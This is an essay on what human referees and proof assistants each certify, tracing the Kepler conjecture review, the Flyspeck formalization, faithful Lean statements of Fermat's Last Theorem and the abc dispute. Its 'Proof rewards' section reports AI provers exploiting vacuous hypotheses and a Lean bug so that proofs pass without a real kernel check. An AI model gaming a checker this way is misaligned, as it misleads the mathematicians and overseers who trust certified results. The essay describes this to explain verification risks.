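# What large formalization projects teach about trusting proofs, from the Kepler conjecture to AI

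## What a proof checker certifies and what a referee certifies

Formalization means rewriting mathematical definitions, statements and proofs in a language that lets a computer check every inference. Mathematicians usually write informal proofs, which are arguments for human readers that leave out steps those readers can supply themselves. Most of the research literature relies only on informal proofs and the people who have read them.

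Since 2003 several groups have formalized long, difficult proofs. Thomas Hales led Flyspeck, which formalized his proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres. The Liquid Tensor Experiment did the same for a complicated new theorem that Peter Scholze had asked others to check. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, and in August 2026 AI systems at the company Anthropic finished a mostly machine-written formalization of it. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis consisting of roughly 17 million lines of code. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, reported that no human could digest it. For that proof a computer's check replaces a referee's, but the two checks cover different things.

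### What a referee does

When a mathematician submits a paper to a journal, the editor asks an expert, usually just one, to judge whether the results are new, correct and worth publishing. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 95 people about refereeing, 87 of them journal editors, and collected more than 100 referee reports. His interviewees said that refereeing a paper usually takes eight to ten hours, though one recalled spending about six weeks on nothing else.

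Many of the interviewees said they do not read line by line. A referee who knows the subject looks for the spot where earlier attempts failed. One interviewee described opening a 70-page paper at page 37 because "this is where the action has to be". Steps that look routine get much less attention, and another interviewee admitted reading the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and simply believing the rest. Referees also normally know whose paper they are reading, and they look harder at the work of a recent PhD than at that of someone whose theorems have held up for decades. Krantz gives similar advice in *A Primer of Mathematical Writing, Second Edition* (2016), where he says referees may leave details unchecked as long as they are confident that the paper is correct and important.

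Referees mostly find gaps, steps they cannot follow, and rarely catch an outright mistake. The author can usually fill these gaps, but not always. When Nick Katz refereed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he emailed question after question that Wiles answered easily, until one exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had missed the same flaw when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof.

A referee also trusts the results that a paper cites. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, point out that a theorem that uses a published result depends on the referee of that earlier paper, and on the referees of the papers it relies on in turn. They also sent a questionnaire to 27 editors, of whom 13 replied. Of the eleven who answered the question about checking, six thought a referee should check all proofs in detail and five thought checking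 some was enough. The editors guessed on average that 52.3 percent of referees do a good job of checking correctness. This percentage deserves little weight, because few editors replied and they were guessing about referees rather than counting errors. Their disagreement about what a referee's job includes seems a more solid finding.

Acceptance by a journal means roughly that an expert found the result plausible, tested the places most likely to fail and had no remaining objections. Editors told Greiffenhagen that this "adds a bit of certainty", and that the harder test comes afterwards, when other people try to use the result. Refereeing also works poorly for long proofs. The referees of Hales's Kepler proof never finished checking it, as *Machine-Assisted Proofs (ICM 2018 Panel)* (2018) notes, and said only that they were 99 percent certain.

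### What a proof assistant does

A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. The best known are Lean, HOL Light and Isabelle. The user writes definitions, then a statement that uses them, then a proof. Each new notion must be defined in terms of existing ones, so users build on earlier work. Lean users, for example, build on mathlib, a shared library of formalized mathematics.

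Hardly anyone writes out the individual logical steps. Users call tactics, small programs that try to fill in part of an argument, for instance by simplifying an expression or doing routine arithmetic. A tactic must output a full proof in a low-level language, and a separate program called the kernel then checks each inference. The online guide page *Trust* explains that nobody needs to trust the tactics, because the kernel rejects the proof a faulty one produces. In *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*, Hales (2013) calls a proof formal once every step has been broken down into the logic's most basic rules and traced to the axioms. To make sure the checker itself is correct, he repeats the recommendation of N. G. de Bruijn, a pioneer of the field, to keep its code short enough for a person to check by hand.

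According to *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026), a proof checker certifies that a theorem's conclusion follows if the axioms and the theorem's hypotheses hold.

Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms, which the *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual describes as known to be consistent. The first, `propext`, makes two propositions equal when each implies the other. The second, `Quot.sound`, makes related objects equal when they are grouped by that relation, just as 1 o'clock and 13 o'clock are the same position on a clock face. The third, `Classical.choice`, produces an element of a collection given only that the collection is not empty. Lean's version of the rule that every statement is either true or false depends on this third axiom.

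Users can add axioms, and a false axiom makes every statement provable. The manual's example uses one to prove 2 = 5. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which an author writes where a proof is missing so that the rest of the file will compile. It uses an axiom that can prove any statement. Lean warns about a theorem that uses `sorry` directly, but the editor's check marks still appear when the `sorry` is in an earlier result on which the theorem depends, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem relies on, directly or indirectly. Authors have begun to report its output. For example, *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026), a large computation in number theory, reports only the three standard axioms and no `sorry`.

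The trusted base is everything that must be right for an accepted proof to mean what people think it means. For a theorem in Lean, it contains the following.

- Lean's logic, with its three axioms, must be free of contradiction. So must any axiom that the author has added.
- The kernel must implement that logic correctly. A soundness bug would let it accept a proof of a false statement, and the summer of 2026 brought real examples. The usual defence is an independent checker, a second program that re-checks the exported proof. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, presented the first complete one for Lean 4 besides the original in C++; it can check all of mathlib and runs 20 to 50 percent slower. Another, nanoda, is in Rust. A bug then does harm only if every checker shares it.
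- The hardware and operating system must work. If the author has handed a calculation to compiled code to save time, Lean's entire compiler must work as well, and the axiom list shows this.
- The definitions must match the notions that mathematicians have in mind. The kernel checks that a definition makes formal sense and nothing more.
- The statement must be faithful, that is, it must express the informal theorem.

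Pollack drew the important distinction in 1998, and *QED at Large* (2020) takes it up. A short program can answer the formal question of whether a proof is derivable in a formal system, but only people who understand the subject can settle the informal question of whether the theorem means what its author claims.

Some tools shrink the informal part without removing it. With comparator, a user who does not trust the source of a proof writes the wanted statement in a separate reference file. The tool builds the submitted proof in isolation, re-checks it, and confirms that it proves the reference statement from permitted axioms only. Someone still has to get the reference file right. Formal checking also leaves out the other half of a referee's work, which is judging whether a paper is interesting. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich observes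 that journals consider this as well as correctness, whereas Lean will certify a fact as trivial as 17 plus 18 equals 35.

### Three versions of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is short enough to show how a statement goes wrong. Informally, if *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are positive integers and *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is never equal to *cⁿ*. In Lean one can write:

```
theorem flt (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
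    (hn : 3 ≤ n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The brackets hold the four numbers and the hypotheses about them, and the conclusion comes after the last colon. The symbol ℕ means the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. This version is faithful, and proving it is as hard as proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, a page in a collection of challenge problems, states the theorem correctly but has `sorry` where the proof should be.

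Now suppose that the author forgets to require positive numbers:

```
theorem flt_unguarded (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : 3 ≤ n) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

This is false, because both sides equal 1 when *a* = 0, *b* = *c* = 1 and *n* = 3. If Lean's logic and kernel are sound, Lean will never accept a proof of it. Anyone who works on the theorem for long will probably find the counterexample, so the mistake is annoying but likely to be caught.

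In the third version the author remembers the hypotheses and types them the wrong way round, `a < 0` for `0 < a`:

```
theorem flt_vacuous (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : a < 0) (hb : b < 0) (hc : c < 0)
    (hn : 3 ≤ n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n :=
  absurd ha (Nat.not_lt_zero a)
```

The last line is a complete proof. `Nat.not_lt_zero` is the library theorem that no natural number is less than zero. The hypothesis `ha` contradicts it, and `absurd` is the rule that anything follows from a contradiction. The argument doesn't use powers, and the same line would prove 2 = 5 from the same hypotheses.

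The kernel correctly accepts this theorem. It is vacuously true because nothing satisfies its hypotheses, just as any claim about natural numbers below zero is true. The axiom list is clean, a second checker also accepts the proof, and it passes comparator too if the reference file contains the same slip. None of these programs is given a record of what Fermat meant, so they cannot detect that this is the wrong theorem, but a person can by reading the hypotheses.

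A reader would spot a slip this crude in seconds, but subtler ones get through. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five collections of formal problems used to test AI provers and reports both kinds of error. Some formal statements replaced "positive integers" with natural numbers without excluding zero. One problem, about the smallest period of a sequence, assumed that no smaller number is a period. The formal definition always counts zero as a period, so nothing could satisfy the hypothesis and a trivial proof went through. Across about 10,000 problems, the audit programs raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a mechanical certificate that something was wrong. Several of the collections are copies of one another, so these figures are not an error rate.

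A careful comparison of the formal statement with the original can miss the problem too. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes formalizing an entry on the zeros of the Fresnel integrals from a standard reference work on mathematical functions. The formal statement passed as faithful when it was translated back into ordinary language. Only a later review of the proof showed that two of the hypotheses, one about completeness and one about ordering, contradicted each other. The project then added a test that replaces the conclusion with a meaningless symbol and checks whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion, and the hypotheses are probably contradictory.

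This danger is harder to exclude in research-level mathematics. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) takes some results from the literature as hypotheses in its formal theorems. The paper acknowledges that if one of these is false as formalized, its main theorems hold vacuously, and that its definitions might describe nothing. Constructing known examples in Lean would rule out the second problem, but the paper does not do this. It judges either failure to be no more likely than an error in its informal proof, which is the kind of judgment referees make.

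### Measures of cost

The de Bruijn factor is the traditional measure of how much length formalization adds. It is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the informal text it follows. De Bruijn expected a constant factor of perhaps 10 or 20. Freek Wiedijk, who defined the factor in *The "de Bruijn factor"*, compares the two files after compression, so that long variable names and blank space do not count. His examples run from 0.44 to 8.8 and cluster around four. He suspects that people choose texts that suit their system, in which case the figure of four would reflect their choices as much as the mathematics. For one short proof in Lean, an online exchange between Carneiro and Chen (2020) gives 5,931 bytes for the formal proof and 1,159 for the informal text, a factor of about five. Carneiro warned that the factor varies a great deal and that general library material should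 usually be left out of the count.

The factor measures length and is a poor measure of labour, which people count in person-years or time per page. Hales estimated in 2008 that one printed page of textbook mathematics took about a week to formalize. Such figures depend on how much of the necessary library already existed. Lines of code are easier to count but less informative, especially when machines write them. Anthropic reports about 13 million lines, excluding mathlib, for its formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, and about 2.5 million of those lines are generated boilerplate. Formalization also takes computing time, both to find a proof and to recheck it. The Erdős-Mollin-Walsh computation rests on 3,524 separately checked certificates. The project relies on stored records of these checks because re-running them at every update would exceed its free computing allowance.

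### Proof rewards

When an AI system is trained with a proof reward, a checker accepts or rejects each proof it writes, and training makes the accepted kind of output more likely. A human formalizer who accidentally proved the vacuous version of Fermat's Last Theorem would correct the hypotheses and start again, because the aim was to prove Fermat's theorem. Under a proof reward, the one-line proof is rewarded as much as a real one and is far easier to find. The human projects are relevant to AI because they show where honest experts made errors that nobody was trying to exploit, and training pushes AI systems towards those same errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues identify at least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that passed only because a bug let Lean report success without an ordinary kernel check. They conclude that provers trained by reward will exploit any loophole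 that gets rewarded. Three proofs are weak evidence for a claim about every such loophole, but Lean's developers already plan for the risk. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends comparator with external checkers for high-risk cases.

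## How referees judged the Kepler proof, 1998 to 2006

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger share of space than the face-centred cubic packing, the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. That share is π/√18, or about 0.7405. Johannes Kepler made the claim in 1611, in a booklet about snowflakes. Thomas Hales and his former student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998, and the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, asked Hales to submit it. The journal's referees tried to check the whole proof and gave up after about four years.

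### How the proof works

To state the conjecture exactly, give every ball radius 1 and record only the centres. A packing is then a set of points no two of which are less than 2 apart. Draw a sphere of radius *r* around a fixed point and count the centres inside it. In the version that Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, use, every packing has a constant *c* such that for every *r* of at least 1 the count is at most

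π*r*³/√18 + *cr*².

Dividing by *r*³ turns the count into a density. The second term allows for balls near the edge of the sphere and becomes negligible as *r* grows. Other packings also reach the bound, because each new layer of balls can sit on the one below in two ways without changing the density.

A packing contains infinitely many balls, so nobody can check all the positions directly. In 1953 László Fejes Tóth proposed looking at one ball and its near neighbours at a time. Each ball has a region of space that is closer to its centre than to any other ball's centre. A proof can't simply show that every ball fills at most 74.05 percent of its region, because some balls can fill more. Twelve balls can surround a central one so that its region is a regular dodecahedron, and the central ball then fills about 75.5 percent of it. The nearby regions must contain more empty space to compensate,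 so a proof has to share the empty space out among neighbouring balls.

Hales and Ferguson used a rule for cutting up space and a score for the surroundings of each ball. If no surroundings can score above a certain number, the Kepler conjecture follows. They had a lot of freedom in choosing the score. In *A Proof of the Kepler Conjecture (unabridged)*, Hales (2005) recalls that they adjusted the score whenever the calculations got stuck. This saved them months or even years, but they had to go back and patch earlier papers. The definition of the rule and the score takes up 49 pages of Hales and Ferguson's *The Kepler Conjecture* (2011), which collects the papers.

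Suppose there is a counterexample, in which the surroundings of some ball score too high. Hales draws these surroundings as a graph, with a dot for each neighbouring ball and a line between dots whose balls are close together. He shows that the graph must satisfy a long list of conditions, and a computer program then generates the roughly 5,000 graphs that could satisfy them.

For each graph, Hales has to show that no real arrangement of balls matches it and beats the bound. This is an optimization problem with up to about 150 variables and complicated nonlinear formulas, far too hard to solve directly. He therefore replaces the formulas with linear conditions that every real arrangement satisfies. Finding a maximum under linear conditions is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. If this maximum does not beat the bound, the graph cannot give a counterexample. Otherwise, the computer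 splits the case into smaller ones and repeats the test on each. The proof uses nearly 100,000 linear programs, typically with 100 to 200 variables and 1,000 to 2,000 conditions each. Three special cases, including the face-centred cubic packing, need separate arguments.

The proof also needs many inequalities about small clusters of balls, which a computer proves by interval arithmetic. The computer finds a range that must contain all of a formula's values over an interval. For example, suppose we want to prove that *x*² − *x* + 1 is positive when *x* is between 0 and 1. Here *x*² lies between 0 and 1 and −*x* lies between −1 and 0, so the total lies between 0 and 2, which doesn't rule out zero. But if we cut the interval in half and repeat the calculation, the total is at least 0.5 on the left half and at least 0.25 on the right, which proves the claim. Hales's programs do the same with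 several variables at once, cutting the region into smaller boxes until they can prove the inequality on each one.

### Why it was hard to referee

Greiffenhagen's interviewees described going straight to the part of a paper where earlier attempts had failed. Much of the Kepler proof has no such part. The theorem follows only if the list of graphs is complete and the computer has eliminated every graph on it, and no graph matters more than another. Robert MacPherson, the *Annals* editor who handled the paper, liked the writer Ian Stewart's comparison of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to *War and Peace* and Hales's proof to a telephone directory.

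The referees needed to know whether the programs calculate what the paper claims, and running them again would only have shown that they give the same output twice. The code and data came to about three gigabytes. As a precaution, Hales and Ferguson had each written their own program for the inequalities so that they could compare results, as Hales (2022) explains in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. This catches a slip by one programmer, but not a mistake in the mathematics that both were following.

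The written part was difficult too. It ran to 250 pages, and Hales and Ferguson had changed their definitions and notation over the several years they spent writing the papers. In a review of Hales's later book, *Dense sphere packings* (2015), the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias notes that even the proof that the original rule divides up space properly is hard to check.

The referees also had recent reasons for caution. Wu-Yi Hsiang of Berkeley had announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1990 and submitted it to the *Annals*, where reviewers found problems. He sent it instead to the *International Journal of Mathematics*, which received it in November 1992 and had printed all 93 pages by the end of 1993. Hales published counterexamples to some of its claims in 1994, and most experts rejected the proof, though Hsiang defended it.

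### The review at the *Annals*

The *Annals* had decided some years earlier to accept computer-assisted proofs, and teams of referees had managed to check the ones it received. MacPherson described the review of Hales's paper in a talk at a Royal Society meeting, and the magazine *Plus* published his account. The journal hoped that checking this proof completely would increase confidence in such proofs generally. It held a conference to start the review, and in 1999 a panel of twelve began work under Gábor Fejes Tóth, the son of László. MacPherson said that the attempt to check the proof completely failed.

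Avigad instead writes in *The Mechanization of Mathematics* that more than four years passed before the referees began in earnest. MacPherson ran the review, so his account is probably more accurate. Hales also thanks the participants in a 1999 workshop on the problem in his acknowledgments.

The panel held seminars over whole academic years. Its members could not inspect all the code, so they ran consistency checks, reconstructed the reasoning behind the steps and studied the assumptions the programs relied on. Hales revised the papers in 2002 in response to their comments, completely rewriting one, and reorganized the series in 2003. Fejes Tóth reported, in 2002 or 2003 depending on the account, that he was 99 percent certain of the proof but that the panel could not certify it. MacPherson told Hales that the panel would never certify it because the referees had run out of energy. In January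 2003 Hales announced that he would have the proof checked formally instead.

The *Annals* decided to publish anyway, at first with a note warning readers that the referees could not check everything. Hales disliked the idea. According to *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing*, a post on a mathematics blog, the editors dropped the note. But Davies (2006), in *Full proof?*, reported in a newspaper for academics that the journal had accepted the paper while admitting that it could not fully confirm the proof.

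The *Annals* printed an abridged version of the proof in 2005. The detailed version filled six papers in a special issue of *Discrete & Computational Geometry* in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. *Plus* had predicted a different split, with the theoretical part in the *Annals* and the computer part in a more specialized journal. The chief referee helped to edit the special issue. In the *Guest Editors' Foreword*, Fejes Tóth and Lagarias (2006) called the proof "a landmark result".

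The editors issued a general policy instead of a warning about this one paper. The policy was still on Annals of Mathematics' *Editorial Board* page in 2026. Under it, the editors will consider computer-assisted proofs of "exceptionally important" theorems. Referees check the human part of a proof in the traditional way. They may not check the computer part line by line, but they look at how the authors guarded against mistakes, for example by using interval arithmetic to control rounding errors, writing code that an outsider can follow and running calculations more than once. Authors must supply their code and its output, which the journal keeps online.

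This policy is sensible for referees with limited time, but acceptance now means that they vouch for the authors' precautions in the computer part rather than its results, and careful programmers still write bugs. *Plus* compared the new approach to the way journals treat experiments, which readers expect other people to repeat. The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) likewise ask authors to let independent researchers examine all relevant calculations, and leave each research community to set its own standards.

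### What the 99 percent referred to

Nearly everyone already believed the Kepler conjecture, so the 99 percent referred to confidence in the proof. It seems to have been an expert's judgment rather than a calculation. *Plus* attributes the figure to Fejes Tóth personally, while other accounts attribute it to the whole panel.

Lagarias's description of the review, which Hales, Adams and colleagues quote, is more informative than the number. The reviewers checked many specific assertions in detail and found them "essentially correct in every case". They became strongly convinced that the approach was essentially correct and led to optimization problems of a manageable size. These are mostly judgments about the method. A reviewer can be sure that a method would work if carried out properly without knowing whether the computer carried it out properly.

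The code was the largest part of the proof left unchecked. Avigad writes that the referees warned they lacked the resources to vouch for it. It is less clear how much of the text they checked. *Plus* reports that they had checked the theoretical part successfully, but MacPherson said that "it was too hard to look at the whole thing". According to a Cambridge University Press blog post, they checked many parts carefully and found no errors, but lacked the energy to check everything. No one claimed to have verified every step, and people who later formalized the proof found a logical gap. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2010) filled it.

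The referees' spot checks found no errors, but the proof needs every case to be right, and a clean sample is much weaker evidence for that than for the claim that nearly every case is right. If exactly one of 5,000 cases were wrong and referees checked 500 at random, they would miss the bad case nine times out of ten. The Kepler referees were in a better position than this, because real bugs often spoil many cases at once, which makes them easier to catch.

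### The gap in Wiles's proof

Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in lectures at Cambridge in June 1993. Earlier work had shown that a counterexample to the theorem would produce an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic equation, that is not modular, meaning that it matches no modular form, an object from another part of number theory. Wiles set out to rule out such a curve by proving that every elliptic curve in a large class that would include it is modular. At one stage he needed an upper bound on the size of an algebraic object called a Selmer group, which he got by extending a recent technique, the construction of an Euler system.

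Nick Katz's questions that summer exposed the flaw. Wiles had not proved that his construction gave the bound in the cases he needed. He tried to fix it through the autumn and acknowledged the problem publicly in December. In September 1994, working with his former student Richard Taylor, he found a way around it by returning to an approach he had abandoned. The *Annals* published the repaired proof in 1995 as two papers, one written with Taylor.

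Refereeing worked very well for Wiles's proof, partly because a lot depended on one step. Katz could ask why that step followed, and Wiles could see that he had no answer. With the Kepler proof, a referee who asks why a particular graph is impossible will often learn only that a linear program gave too low a value. The Wiles episode is also a reason to be cautious about expert confidence. If someone had asked Katz how likely the proof was to be correct after the lectures in which he missed the flaw, he would presumably have given a high percentage.

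### The dispute over the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers with *a* + *b* = *c* and no common factor. The radical is the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. It is usually larger than *c*, but for 5 + 27 = 32 the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so the radical is only 30. The conjecture says that *c* is rarely much larger than the radical. More precisely, for any exponent greater than 1, only finitely many triples have *c* greater than the radical raised to that exponent.

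In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. They run to hundreds of pages and use his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which few other people had learned. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days discussing the proof with him in Kyoto in March 2018. They concluded that the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper has a gap that no small change can repair. They argued that the crucial inequality gives no information once you keep track of how the theory's many copies of the same objects relate to one another. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory by treating copies as identical when it has to keep them separate.

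The journal of Mochizuki's institute still published the papers in 2021. He was its chief editor but took no part in handling the submission. Scholze and Stix did not change their minds, and most number theorists outside Mochizuki's circle still regarded the conjecture as open. The mathematician Kirti Joshi has since proposed his own way of completing the argument, but both Scholze and Mochizuki rejected it.

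The two sides disagreed about whether a step follows, which a proof checker is designed to determine. Lack of effort was not the problem, and the critics could point to the exact place where they thought the proof failed. In 2025 Mochizuki himself supported formalizing his theory in Lean, but by the end of that year there was no formal proof of Corollary 3.12. Such a proof should largely end the dispute over this step, because writing it would require stating exactly which copies are equal and which are not. A formal proof of the abc conjecture itself would be easier still to judge, because the conjecture's statement is short and outsiders could confirm that it was formalized faithfully without learning the theory. A failed attempt would settle much less, since Mochizuki's supporters could blame the people who tried. Scholze asked for a computer check of one of his own theorems in 2020.

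### Later use and new proofs

Greiffenhagen's editors thought the harder test of a proof came after publication, when other people used it. Over the years, people also teach a result, simplify it and find new proofs. In *Accepted proofs*, Granville (2023) discusses proofs that turned out to be flawed but that people could correct because the overall plan was robust.

Other mathematicians, for example, reworked and developed the methods in Wiles's proof, and by 2001 Taylor and three colleagues had extended his result to all elliptic curves over the rational numbers. People who adapt an argument this way have to understand why each step holds, so they have a good chance of noticing if one doesn't.

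Mochizuki and several co-authors have published further results that build on his theory, but these have not settled whether his proof of the abc conjecture is correct. A reader who rejects Corollary 3.12 has no reason to accept any result that depends on it.

The defence is also weak for the Kepler proof as it stood in 2006. Anyone who cites the theorem uses the number π/√18, which people had believed to be correct for centuries, and doesn't use the linear programs. If the conjecture is true, a bug in one of those programs could go unnoticed forever. Poonen (2018) quotes a review in MathSciNet, a database of mathematical publications, according to which most mathematicians considered and "assumed" the whole proof to be correct. I think "assumed" is the right word, because hardly any of them could have checked it.

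The *Annals* said it hoped to encourage new proofs. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a simpler way to divide up space. He seemed at first to claim a new proof, but his calculations were incomplete and he backed away from the claim. Hales then built a new version of his proof on Marchal's idea. Lagarias calls it a second-generation proof, independent of the first, and it does use a different inequality and different calculations. But both came from Hales, they follow the same general outline, and the new version relies even more heavily on computers. Referees would have had the same trouble with it, but Hales wrote it for a proof assistant to check.

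## The Flyspeck formal proof, 2003 to 2017

Hales announced his plan for a formal proof in January 2003, at a mathematics meeting in Baltimore. The proof would cover both the written argument and the computer calculations that the referees had not been able to check. He called the project Flyspeck. According to the Flyspeck home page, the name came from a dictionary search for a word with the letters F, P and K in that order, for "Formal Proof of Kepler". Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi did most of the work and finished on 10 August 2014. The official account appeared in 2017 with 22 authors.

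### A new proof to formalize

In a critical retrospective written in 2022 and posted in 2024, Hales divides formalizers into scribes, who copy the original proof faithfully, and revisionists, who overhaul it. He counts himself among the revisionists. Each week he asked whether revising the mathematics or formalizing what he had would help more, and until shortly before the end he always chose to revise. Other large projects had started from polished second-generation proofs, but his proof was new and had never been completely reviewed.

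At first the revision lengthened the text to nearly 600 pages, because the original proof divided space by a complicated rule that had to be stated precisely enough for a computer. Hales feared the text would reach 1,000 pages. Switching to Marchal's simpler way of dividing space shortened it to about 300, but added cases and made the computer calculations longer.

Hales published the result in 2012 as the book *Dense Sphere Packings*. It is a blueprint, a detailed informal proof that breaks the argument into small steps and links each one to its formal version with a random seven-letter code. For example, OUIJTWY marks the lemma that the two acute angles of a right triangle add up to π/2. The same code appears in the formal proof, so people could still find the lemma after Hales renumbered everything. The book and the formal proof developed together, and Hales kept revising the text when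 the formalization ran into trouble. An unpublished 84-page appendix supplied details that the book skipped.

The blueprint also replaced drawings of graphs with hypermaps, which Georges Gonthier had used to formalize the four colour theorem. A hypermap is a finite set with three rules for moving from one element to another. Applying all three in turn always leads back to the starting element. A hypermap holds the same information as a graph drawn on a sphere, but a computer can handle it without a theory of curves and surfaces.

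### The written argument in HOL Light

Hales chose the proof assistant HOL Light for most of the project. Its kernel has only a few hundred lines of code, with ten basic rules of inference and three axioms. John Harrison had developed a good library of real analysis for it, and he extended this library to cover volumes, convex sets and polyhedra.

The written argument reduces a question about infinitely many balls to a question about the neighbours of a single ball. The proof uses Marchal's rule to cut space into cells and gives each cell a number that depends on its volume, angles and edge lengths. The first key inequality is that the numbers for the cells meeting along certain edges always add up to at least zero. Given this inequality, the problem no longer involves volumes, only the distances between balls.

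The second key inequality gives a weight to each neighbour of a central ball. All balls have radius 1, so a neighbour that touches the central ball has its centre at distance 2, and its weight is 1. The weight falls steadily to 0 at distance 2.52. If *d* stands for the distance of a neighbour, the inequality says

Σ (2.52 − *d*)/0.52 ≤ 12,

where the sum runs over all neighbours with *d* between 2 and 2.52. In the face-centred cubic packing every ball touches twelve others and the next nearest are about 2.83 away, so the sum is exactly 12. A counterexample to the Kepler conjecture would have to break this inequality somewhere. The rest of the proof shows that nothing can break it, and it is enough to consider at most 15 neighbours.

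The Hanoi group and the American student Jason Rute began formalizing the text in 2008, and a conference in Hanoi the next year brought in many more people. Mark Adams, who managed the Hanoi group, explains in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016) that Hales divided the text into about 700 lemmas and offered a cash bounty for a formal proof of each. Around ten people earned bounties. Contributors could use any method, provided that the script proved the agreed statement and added no axioms, and Hales re-ran every script before accepting it. The finished formalization of the text has about 450,000 lines, which HOL Light expands into some 1.3 billion basic inferences.

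### The list of graphs in Isabelle

The project first succeeded with the list of tame graphs, Hales's term for the graphs that a counterexample could match. In the original proof, a Java program of more than 2,000 lines generated this list, and the referees had only glanced at the code.

In her PhD thesis in Munich, supervised by Tobias Nipkow, Gertrud Bauer began proving in the proof assistant Isabelle that the list is complete, and Nipkow finished the proof. They rewrote the Java program as definitions inside Isabelle's logic. The program starts with a polygon and repeatedly divides it. To save time, it discards unfinished graphs that can no longer become tame. The hard part was proving that it never discards a graph that could still become tame. Simpler rules for discarding graphs are easier to justify but leave more graphs to search, so Bauer and Nipkow simplified Hales's rules as far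 as the running time allowed. They could safely keep some graphs that aren't tame, because a later stage of the proof eliminates them.

The first version of the search, from 2006, went through more than 20 million graphs and confirmed that Hales's original list was complete. It also cut the list from 5,128 graphs to 2,771, because the rest were duplicates or not tame. Under the blueprint's new definition of tame, the search goes through about two billion graphs, and the list has 18,762.

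The search takes only a few hours because Isabelle translates the program into an ordinary programming language, runs it, and accepts the result as a theorem, a shortcut that HOL Light's kernel does not allow. The translation and the compiler therefore become part of the trusted base, as Lean's compiler does when an author uses it to speed up a calculation.

### The linear programs and the inequalities

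Each tame graph comes with nonlinear conditions that a matching arrangement of balls would have to satisfy. As in the original proof, the team replaced the nonlinear conditions with linear ones and showed that these contradict each other. Steven Obua used Isabelle to eliminate 2,565 of the 2,771 graphs then on the list. Alexey Solovyev later redid the work in HOL Light and completed it for the new list. About half of the graphs needed splitting into smaller cases, which brought the total to 43,078 linear programs. HOL Light checks them all in about 15 hours.

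This check doesn't depend on the software that solves the linear programs. Hales and colleagues illustrate the method with a small example, which in simplified form has the conditions

*x* − 1.42*y* ≤ 3.15,  *x* + *y* ≤ 6,  *x* ≥ 5,  *y* ≥ 0.

Multiplying the first condition by 0.704 and adding the second gives 1.704*x* + 0.00032*y* ≤ 8.2176. But *x* is at least 5 and *y* is at least 0, so the left side is at least 8.52, and the conditions contradict each other. Finding the number 0.704 may take a sophisticated program, but checking it takes only arithmetic. In Flyspeck, ordinary software finds such numbers and HOL Light does the arithmetic. A bug in the software can at worst produce numbers that fail this check.

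The nonlinear inequalities needed by far the most computing. There are nearly a thousand, each with up to six variables, typically the edge lengths of a tetrahedron. Solovyev's program proves them by interval arithmetic, with a refinement that Hales and Ferguson had already used. The refinement evaluates a formula at the middle of an interval, then uses limits on its slope and curvature to bound how much its value can change across the interval. For *x* − arctan *x* with *x* between 1 and 2, plain interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.11 to 1.22, which doesn't rule out zero. The refined method gives 0.108 to 0.927, which proves the value is positive without splitting the interval.

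Hales had reworked the inequalities until an ordinary program could check them in about ten hours. HOL Light is much slower because it has to prove every addition and multiplication as a small theorem instead of using the processor's built-in arithmetic for fractions. To speed this up, Solovyev built large multiplication tables inside HOL Light and used no more decimal places than each calculation needed. Even so, the check took about 5,000 processor-hours on Microsoft's cloud computers in July and August 2014. That is roughly 500 times as long as the ordinary program took, although the two figures come from different machines.

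### Errors in the published proof

In 2010, when they thought the project was about half finished, Hales and colleagues published a list of about 45 errata in the original proof. Many are harmless, such as "supposed" for "suppose", a misplaced decimal point, and a section printed in the wrong place. The journal version also omitted the definitions of two constants that the 2002 preprint had defined.

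Other entries are gaps in the mathematics. One proof combined two ways of dividing space without showing that they were compatible. A list of cases left out one type. In one lemma, a bound did not follow directly from an earlier theorem as stated, and the repair needed several new computer calculations. Any of these gaps, if unfixable, could have undermined the proof.

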